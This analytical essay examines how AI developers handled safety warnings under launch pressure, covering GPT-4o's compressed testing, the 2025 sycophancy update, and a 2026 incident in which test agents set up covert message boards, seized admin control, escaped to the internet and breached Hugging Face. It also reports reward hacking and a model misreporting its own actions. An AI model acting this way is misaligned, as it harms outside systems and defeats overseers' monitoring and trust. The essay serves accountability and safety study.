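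The delay argument therefore justifies accepting a specific fault when the fleet's advantage is well established, the fault adds little harm, and the only way to avoid it is to withdraw a large share of the cars. It does not cover a fault that the company could avoid by changing a map or timetable for a few weeks, because Kalra and Groves compared launch dates years apart. Keeping robotaxis away from school buses until the software works does not postpone driverless cars by years.

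## When the launch date is fixed before the tests are finished

A robotaxi company can restrict its fleet street by street or hour by hour after the cars are on the road. An AI developer usually makes its biggest safety decision at launch, often after it has already set the date.

Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 April, test it for a month and launch it on 1 May. Training runs three weeks late. The company has booked a venue, briefed its customers and heard that a rival will launch in May, so nobody moves the date, and the testers are left with nine days. Testing comes last, so every earlier delay shortens it without any manager deciding to cut it. This can happen even if the date isn't public, as long as everyone assumes it.

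Testing is compressed when testers run every planned test in less time. The results may be sound, but there is little time to interpret them, fix a fault and test the fix. Testing is incomplete when testers drop some tests or run them on an earlier version of the model, so the company does not know what those tests would have found in the version it launches. Managers can also override a bad result by launching because other results look better, even if the testing was thorough and unhurried.

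Shortening a test can weaken it even when the testers finish it, because looking for dangerous behaviour is partly an open-ended search. Suppose a tester finds a certain fault once in every 20 days of work on average. Five testers working for four weeks put in 100 days, and the chance that they all miss the fault is e^(−100/20), or less than 1%. In one week they put in 25 days, and the chance rises to e^(−25/20), or about 29%. Twenty testers could do the full search in a week, but they might still find the fault too late to repair it before the launch.

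### GPT-4o and the week of testing

The launch of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in spring 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy on testing for catastrophic risks. Three people said members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

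A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected this, and in April he and the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

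These accounts differ more on whether the process was acceptable than on the facts. The testing was compressed, but nobody has shown that it was incomplete or described a bad result that managers ignored. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. Their warning was about the timetable, and the fallback plan partly addressed it. The plan was a good precaution because a tester could report a bad result without having to stop the launch, since OpenAI would have launched a different model on the same date. That also makes the party look less damning. However, the plan depended on somebody recognising an alarming result within days, and the people responsible for that already knew they would have to hurry.

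Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing several years, and the quoted statement does not mention GPT-4o or any other release. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He had left in February 2024, so he was probably thinking of earlier products. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The Atlantic article reports that OpenAI's board had learned by late 2023 of a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols. Together, these accounts make it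 less likely that the problems with the GPT-4o launch were isolated, but they reveal little about any particular decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively eager to please, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week after the release, explains how it happened.

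During one stage of training, a model writes answers and a set of reward signals scores them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to like agreement, so the new signal probably favoured it. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

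OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the update, and those that tested behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, in sessions that staff called "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call".

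This is the clearest override an AI developer has admitted. It is weaker evidence of schedule pressure, because OpenAI attributes the decision to the user data in its post-mortem and mentions no deadline. The warning was also mild. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt the earlier ones were slightly off. If they felt that way about most updates, this warning would hardly have stood out.

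### Why numbers beat impressions

The A/B test was less independent than it looked because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge it. Flattery can raise approval in both training and testing, so the test was more likely to favor the fault than to expose it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

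A test can also measure the wrong thing very precisely. If 10,000 people compare two models and 52% prefer the new one, chance alone would almost never produce that margin. Testers who feel that something is wrong have no comparable figure. But the 52% measures only average preference after a short time, so it can miss a harm that is too rare to show up among 10,000 people but would still affect many of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

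The testers' vagueness made the warning harder to act on. A manager can try to reproduce a specific problem, such as a model praising people for stopping their medication, but if a tester says only that the model feels off, the manager has to decide whether to trust the tester. Roger Boisjoly had a similar problem the night before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify the risk from cold seals.

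A vague impression is still a good reason to look for something measurable. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, written a few dozen prompts in which the user is plainly wrong, and counted how often the old and new models agreed with the user. That would probably have taken days. In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding the model, and doesn't mention a short delay to find out what was bothering the testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

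OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to block launches. Now somebody must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block it. The company also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates.

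These rules make it easier for a tester to stop a launch over a concern they cannot quantify. They do not specify how many testers must be concerned, or how strong their concerns must be. OpenAI could hardly release anything if every doubt blocked a launch, so whoever applies the rules must still judge which doubts are enough to stop one.

### From months to days

Two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had sharply reduced its safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the story, which said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months of testing GPT-4 received before its 2023 launch, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

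The comparison exaggerates the loss, because engineers can often reuse one model's tests on the next, and automated tests run much faster than human ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, pointed to automation and said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation saves less time when engineers have to interpret an unexpected result or repair the model afterwards.

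The report also suggests that some testing was incomplete as well as compressed, a problem that more time for the existing tests would not have solved. OpenAI had committed to testing what people could do with a model after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised data, such as data on dangerous biology. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

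OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that is still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. The company may have been right about those models, but it should still check, because in the sycophancy episode several changes that had each looked harmless became harmful in combination. A developer can check by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version and comparing the results.

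METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" and gave the model only simple tools. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A capable model can therefore look safer because testers had less time to find out what it could do. METR did not say that OpenAI had ignored a dangerous result, and it added that testing before release is not sufficient by itself.

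### Launches that OpenAI delayed or dropped

OpenAI changed its plans because of test results at least twice in 2026. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that it paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that the company would limit Astra's release because of the hacking risk. Two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections and confirmed in its *Safety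 overview* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level.

OpenAI planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

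A warning from inside OpenAI stopped a planned launch. The company announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, which would have been a convenient place to promote a new model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, whereas Zeff writes that OpenAI dropped the release to concentrate on the safety of later models.

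Conditions were unusually favourable to caution that week. OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training after its agents accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The company also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). And the researchers had bad test scores, not just a feeling that something was off. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes let measured results stop a launch, but it does not show that the company would follow the rule about qualitative warnings when test scores were good and it faced a rival's launch.

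The public evidence about other AI developers is thinner. Days before OpenAI paused some of its work in August, its main rival, Anthropic, had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to keep releasing models. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team, had resigned in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he named no release and did not say specifically why he was leaving. None of this establishes that anyone at Anthropic overrode a warning to meet a launch date.

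### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use it, and repairs what goes wrong. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Tests before release will never find every fault.
2. Ordinary use reveals faults that the testers missed.
3. The developer will notice those faults quickly and can correct or withdraw the model.
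4. The harm done in the meantime is smaller than the harm of waiting.

Hardly anyone disputes that tests before release miss some faults. OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that "Our evals won't catch everything", and METR made a similar point about testing before release. This is a reason to keep monitoring a system after launch, but it doesn't justify skipping a test that would have taken another week and found a fault before users did.

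The sycophancy episode only partly supports the second premise. Users made the problem unmistakable, but some testers had already sensed it, so the release mostly confirmed what they suspected. OpenAI also had not foreseen how many people would ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That supports the premise better, because OpenAI would have found it hard to learn this from testers.

OpenAI responded quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. But flattery is easy to see, and users might go months without complaining about a model that misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in testing, because they would not know it was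 doing so.

Delaying a launch keeps a useful product from people and slows the developer's learning. If a fault is going to appear in some model, it is better to find it in a weak one, where it does less harm. This was a strong argument against waiting when the worst likely outcome was an embarrassing answer. It becomes weaker as models gain the ability to do serious damage before anyone can intervene.

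### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson challenged that premise in October 2026 in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published after he resigned from the company. During his three and a half years there, he helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care.

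Robinson argues that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these are growing as the systems become more capable. His main example is from earlier that year, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that AI companies should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He also wants the science of alignment to improve before companies build much stronger models, and he thinks the incentives will have to come largely from outside.

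Every method fails periodically, as a defender of iterative deployment can point out, and airlines and nuclear plants learned many of their rules from accidents. Robinson's point is about how large a failure the system allows. A deadline is especially dangerous to layered protection because it can weaken every layer at once. Suppose a launch has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 launches. All three will fail together once in a million launches. If a rushed schedule makes each fail once in ten launches, all three will fail together once in a thousand.

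His analogy also fits less well because aircraft engineers can usually state what a part must withstand and test it against that limit, while Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of alignment "coarse". People hired from aviation would help with procedures, such as who may stop a launch and how to follow up an alarm, but they could not bring a proven test of whether a model is honest.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, monitoring and outside evaluation. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company learns only by failing in public. But several of its new safeguards followed incidents,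 as Robinson's description would predict. Iterative deployment, which relies on watching released models, also could not have caught the Hugging Face breach in time, because the agents did the damage during testing.

The essay is a resignation statement, so it is weak evidence about any single launch, and the published quotations from it do not identify a warning that a manager overrode. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology article, quotes readers who want people who quit AI companies on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but while money may explain why someone can afford to speak, it doesn't make the criticism wrong. Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI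 Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices". His most useful testimony may be his reason for not staying to push for change, which was that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them.

### What a rollback can repair

When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can replace a bad version for everyone. This works well for faults like flattery, a rude tone or needless refusals, which disappear with the version that had them. The total harm depends on how many people use the model, how often it harms them, and how long the developer takes to notice and respond. Releasing the model to a few users first, or monitoring it more closely, reduces the harm.

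A rollback does not undo what people have already done on the model's advice. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had stopped taking medication or left a job during the weekend of the sycophantic update. A developer also cannot take back information. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software and explains it to a criminal, the criminal still knows about it after the developer withdraws the model. The same applies to private files that an agent has copied.

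Releasing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, is the hardest step to reverse, because anyone who downloads them can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". If the model had been released with a fault, OpenAI might have produced a better second version, but it could not have made anyone stop using the first.

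## How warning signs were lost between teams: OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

The people who decided to release OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had heard the testers' doubts and discounted them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the weeks before, decision-makers at OpenAI seem to have discounted some doubts and never heard others.

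A company that "knew" of a danger may have had one manager with all the facts or four teams with one fact each, and these situations need different remedies. If a manager understood a warning and overrode it, a better alert system would only have delivered the warning sooner. A more cautious manager would not have helped if the warning got lost between teams, because they would have had the same incomplete information.

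Investigators find it hardest to establish whether the people who received a warning understood it. Suppose someone files a ticket reporting that one copy of a model left a note for another. A security engineer might take this for a curiosity and close the ticket, while a researcher who studies how models behave would realise that tests meant to be separate no longer were.

### From the first observation to the disclosure

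Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026. They amount to a company post-mortem, published while OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded. They give the dates of the main decisions but very few of the reasons.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models. It ran many copies of them as agents, each working on its own task, and for many tasks it did not allow internet access or contact between agents. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using shared software as a message board for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. This did not lead to a shutdown, and OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

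On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and recognised that agents taking the test were using the shared software as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and agents continued to use the software heavily.

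That activity crashed the software late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and had a rebuilt version running within about six hours of opening the incident. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the board, which was the most visible sign of a wider problem, although OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage.

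By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.

Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff back to ExploitGym. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They called Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in. OpenAI stopped the test and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agent was responsible,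 which agrees with these dates. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every run involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

### Who overrode a warning and who never received it

The decision of 27 June comes closest to an override. The responders had identified the behaviour, and the run continued without anyone resolving it. But OpenAI says only that the on-call staff "advised" that the run did not need to stop. It does not say who received the advice, whether that person could have rejected it, or what reasons the staff gave.

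Staff may have had an ordinary reason for letting the runs continue. A tool that looks for signs of hacking will often go off during a hacking test. Suppose 98 of every 100 such alerts come from a model attacking the target that its testers chose. Staff who let every run continue will be right 98 times, and if they stop every run, they will never finish a test. Letting runs continue is sensible when the alerts look routine, but not once somebody has found agents communicating across tests that are meant to be separate, because that isn't part of the exercise.

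How much the responders could see also matters. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer et al., Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, but does not make clear how much of this had happened by 27 June. The responders' advice is hard to defend if most of it had, but easier to understand if they saw only a few odd notes. They may also not have known that agents had first gained administrator access the evening before.

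Nguyen and colleagues list the June alert as "overridden" and the May observation as "ignored". The first label is reasonable, but the second goes further than the evidence. The team that saw the message board in May may have kept it to itself (a failure to speak), reported it to a manager who did nothing (an override), or posted it in a channel that no security manager read (a lost warning). OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs", which could cover any of these.

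If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders of the July response are the best example of people whom a warning never reached. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the "existence" of the message board and the "significance" of the communication "were not apparent" to them, which leaves open whether anyone had told them. The June responders had identified the message board only eight days earlier, so the company's incident files probably contained a record of it. The July leaders may have had access to that record without reading it or seeing why it mattered.

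They also had a warning of their own, since agents had just taken control of a company system. They responded by quickly repairing the software and reporting the flaw to its maker. But they treated the episode as a software flaw, and OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the episode meant for containing the models or for how the models behaved. Restarting the tests overrode the warning only if someone involved knew that the repair did not fix the larger problem.

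OpenAI says the gap arose because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. This is plausible. A security team finds and fixes weaknesses, while an alignment team studies why a model behaves as it does. A model that breaks into its developer's servers to cheat on a test is a problem for both teams, so each can assume the other is handling it.

Staff may also have taken the signs less seriously because they were used to seeing models cheat. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as a common problem. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Staff might have taken the message board for another trick, much as NASA engineers got used to soot behind the O-rings. Nobody has published evidence of what the OpenAI staff thought.

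### What an earlier response could have changed

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking later tests, and they got out through a flaw OpenAI did not know about. Stopping could have helped if it had led someone to examine the shared software. OpenAI would then have discovered the agents' administrator access about a week sooner and had more time to investigate what they were doing with it.

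If OpenAI had kept the hacking tests switched off after 5 July, the breach would almost certainly not have happened that week. But a pause is useful only if people learn something during it. A team still unaware of the message board could have restarted the same tests in August with the same result.

The May observation was the most useful warning, because the model mainly responsible for the breach was among those in training in May and June. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that models sometimes received positive rewards after using unintended methods, which can reinforce the behaviour. Researchers who understood this in late May could have changed the training, and the model in the July tests might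 have been less prone to cheat. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed", so it is unclear how much changing the training would have helped.

The two documents OpenAI published on the same day differ on how much blame staff bear for not responding sooner. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI admits that staff ought to have acted, not only that there were signs to act on.

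The stronger word fits the June alert better than the May observation, because people investigated the alert and understood at least part of it, while very little is known about the observation. In fairness to the responders, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the breach the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. But ExploitGym existed to measure whether models could find and exploit real flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, so the staff running it had more reason than almost anyone to take the possibility of an attack like this seriously.

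### Two employees' emails

OpenAI's account of these weeks does not mention a deadline. The evidence for schedule pressure comes from a New York Times article of 29 September 2026, part of which appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

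If the article's account is accurate, the executives answered the two employees' warning and gave the release date as their reason for going ahead. The article's opening says the executives ignored the employees, but this would be an override, and a rare one in which managers cited the schedule in writing.

The published evidence is thin. The reporters saw messages in which the employees described their worries. The sentence about the reply does not name a source, so the reporters may have read the reply or relied on the employees' description. The article names neither the executives nor the models and gives no date beyond "months before". The exchange would look less dismissive if, for example, a later reply had promised better monitoring after the release.

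*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them. He added that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. The summary includes no denial that the emails or the reply existed. 杨 also writes that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

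AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Their account makes it easier to believe that the two employees wrote such emails. It also makes a single release date a less likely explanation for the problem, since the complaints continued through many releases.

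### Whether the deadline caused the breach

The obvious inference is that executives refused better monitoring to protect a launch date, and that the missing monitoring let the breach happen. OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It did not run its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, on the tests that led to the breach, although it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests, so they seem to have identified a weakness that mattered later.

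OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That supports the employees, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result is weak evidence of what the version available in spring would have caught. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash has the same limitation. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June staff received one, found out what was happening and let the run continue.

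A stronger objection to the inference is that the model behind most of the breach had no launch date. A week after disclosing the incident, OpenAI explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The original disclosure on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) had called it a "pre-release model", which sounded like a product on its way to customers. The executives' reply, however, was about releasing models on time. If the emails concerned tests of a different model, the deadline may have had nothing to do with the prototype.

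The models shared a testing environment, which weakens this objection. OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part in the breach. If executives declined to monitor such tests in order to release one model sooner, every other model that used the same environment also went unmonitored, including prototypes with no release date.

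The restart on 7 July also invites suspicion, because it came two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over a company system. OpenAI does not explain why the restart came so soon. Someone may have been worried about a launch, but the responders may just as well have believed that they had fixed the fault. OpenAI acknowledges that tighter controls after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity", so safety and speed did conflict, but this applied to research in general and is not evidence of a particular deadline.

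Other developers' experience suggests that OpenAI's schedule cannot be the whole explanation. 杨 notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped their tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. All four companies compete, so pressure to move fast may have contributed in each case. But the incidents could also share a technical cause, if models became able to defeat test environments sooner than the environments' builders expected.

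OpenAI's documents prove that the company let work continue after signs of trouble, that its monitoring had a gap, and that poor escalation contributed to the breach. They do not prove that anyone made these decisions to meet a deadline. The emails suggest that executives accepted weak monitoring because of the release schedule. If the full exchange confirms this, schedule pressure helps explain the monitoring gap, but not why the leaders in July didn't know what the May team and the June responders knew. Clearer rules about who had to tell whom might have fixed that without delaying any model.

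Records that OpenAI probably still has could answer most of the open questions:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Whom did the team tell about its observation in May? | The team's messages and tickets from 26 May onwards |
| Why did the run continue on 27 June? | The incident ticket, with the advice and the name of whoever received it |
| Did a deadline influence the restart on 7 July? | The approval to restart, read alongside the release calendar |
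| Which tests were the executives discussing? | The complete email threads, with dates and recipients |

OpenAI may publish some of this when it finishes reviewing its response. The outside investigation by METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, focused on the models. Nguyen and colleagues quote METR's statement that it did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are also looking into the incident, and they have more power to obtain documents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators could also question former employees, including Korbak and Balesni, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni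 write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the breach.

### Did "rogue agents" do it?

Many early accounts focused on the models. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* is typical, and Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a television station's headline that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that the company's first disclosure was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission of fault. Although it is embarrassing for a developer to report that its model escaped, the report also advertises how capable the model is.

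Nguyen and colleagues argue that words like "rogue" and "misaligned" hide management decisions. In their view, a model's outputs result from human choices about its goals, permissions and supervision, and the breach was a conventional failure of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. They warn that starting an investigation with the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus goes further, writing of "so-called rogue agents (which actually do what they are programmed to do)" and calling for OpenAI's management to go.

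OpenAI's own findings partly support the critics. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Staff had left those protections out of the July tests to measure the model's full ability. Their choice was defensible for a test of hacking, but it had a large effect on what the agents did.

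OpenAI's account also fits the critics' complaint. Its summary repeatedly quotes the agents' written reasoning and describes their division of labour in detail, but covers the staff's decisions in a few short passages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Readers can therefore learn what an agent wrote just before the attack, but not why the on-call staff let the run continue two weeks earlier.

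Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, though, so Marcus is wrong if he means that they followed instructions. Developers train such models rather than programming them line by line, and training can produce behaviour that no one intended or foresaw. OpenAI accurately described the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". A company that treated the breach purely as lax supervision might build stronger test environments but keep training models to look for ways around them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom 杨 quotes, blames the company both for poor security and for sloppy training that left the models inclined to act this way.

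An account of the breach should cover both what the agents did without orders and any decisions by OpenAI that may have made it possible. "Misaligned" is a useful word for the agents' behavior, but it shouldn't replace a description of the company's decisions. For example, "Agents regained internet access on 8 July" is true but leaves out that OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before. Of those two events, only the restart was a decision made by people whom an investigator can question.

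## Why employees stay silent, and what happens to those who speak

Many people who see a problem at work never raise it, unlike the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 34 remembered at least one important issue that they had felt unable to raise with a superior.

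About three in ten said others might see them as complainers or troublemakers. Nearly as many feared damaging a relationship, a quarter thought speaking up would be useless, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample was too small and informal to give reliable percentages for workers in general, but the answers suggest that a company that attributes all silence to fear will misunderstand much of it.

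### Four reasons for saying nothing

Fear of punishment is the most familiar reason employees stay silent. In November 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it surveyed the employees who checked its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers don't prove that managers pressured anyone, but these employees' job was to object to unsafe designs. In 2024 an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA found that a reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, which is hard to prove because a small pay rise can have other explanations.

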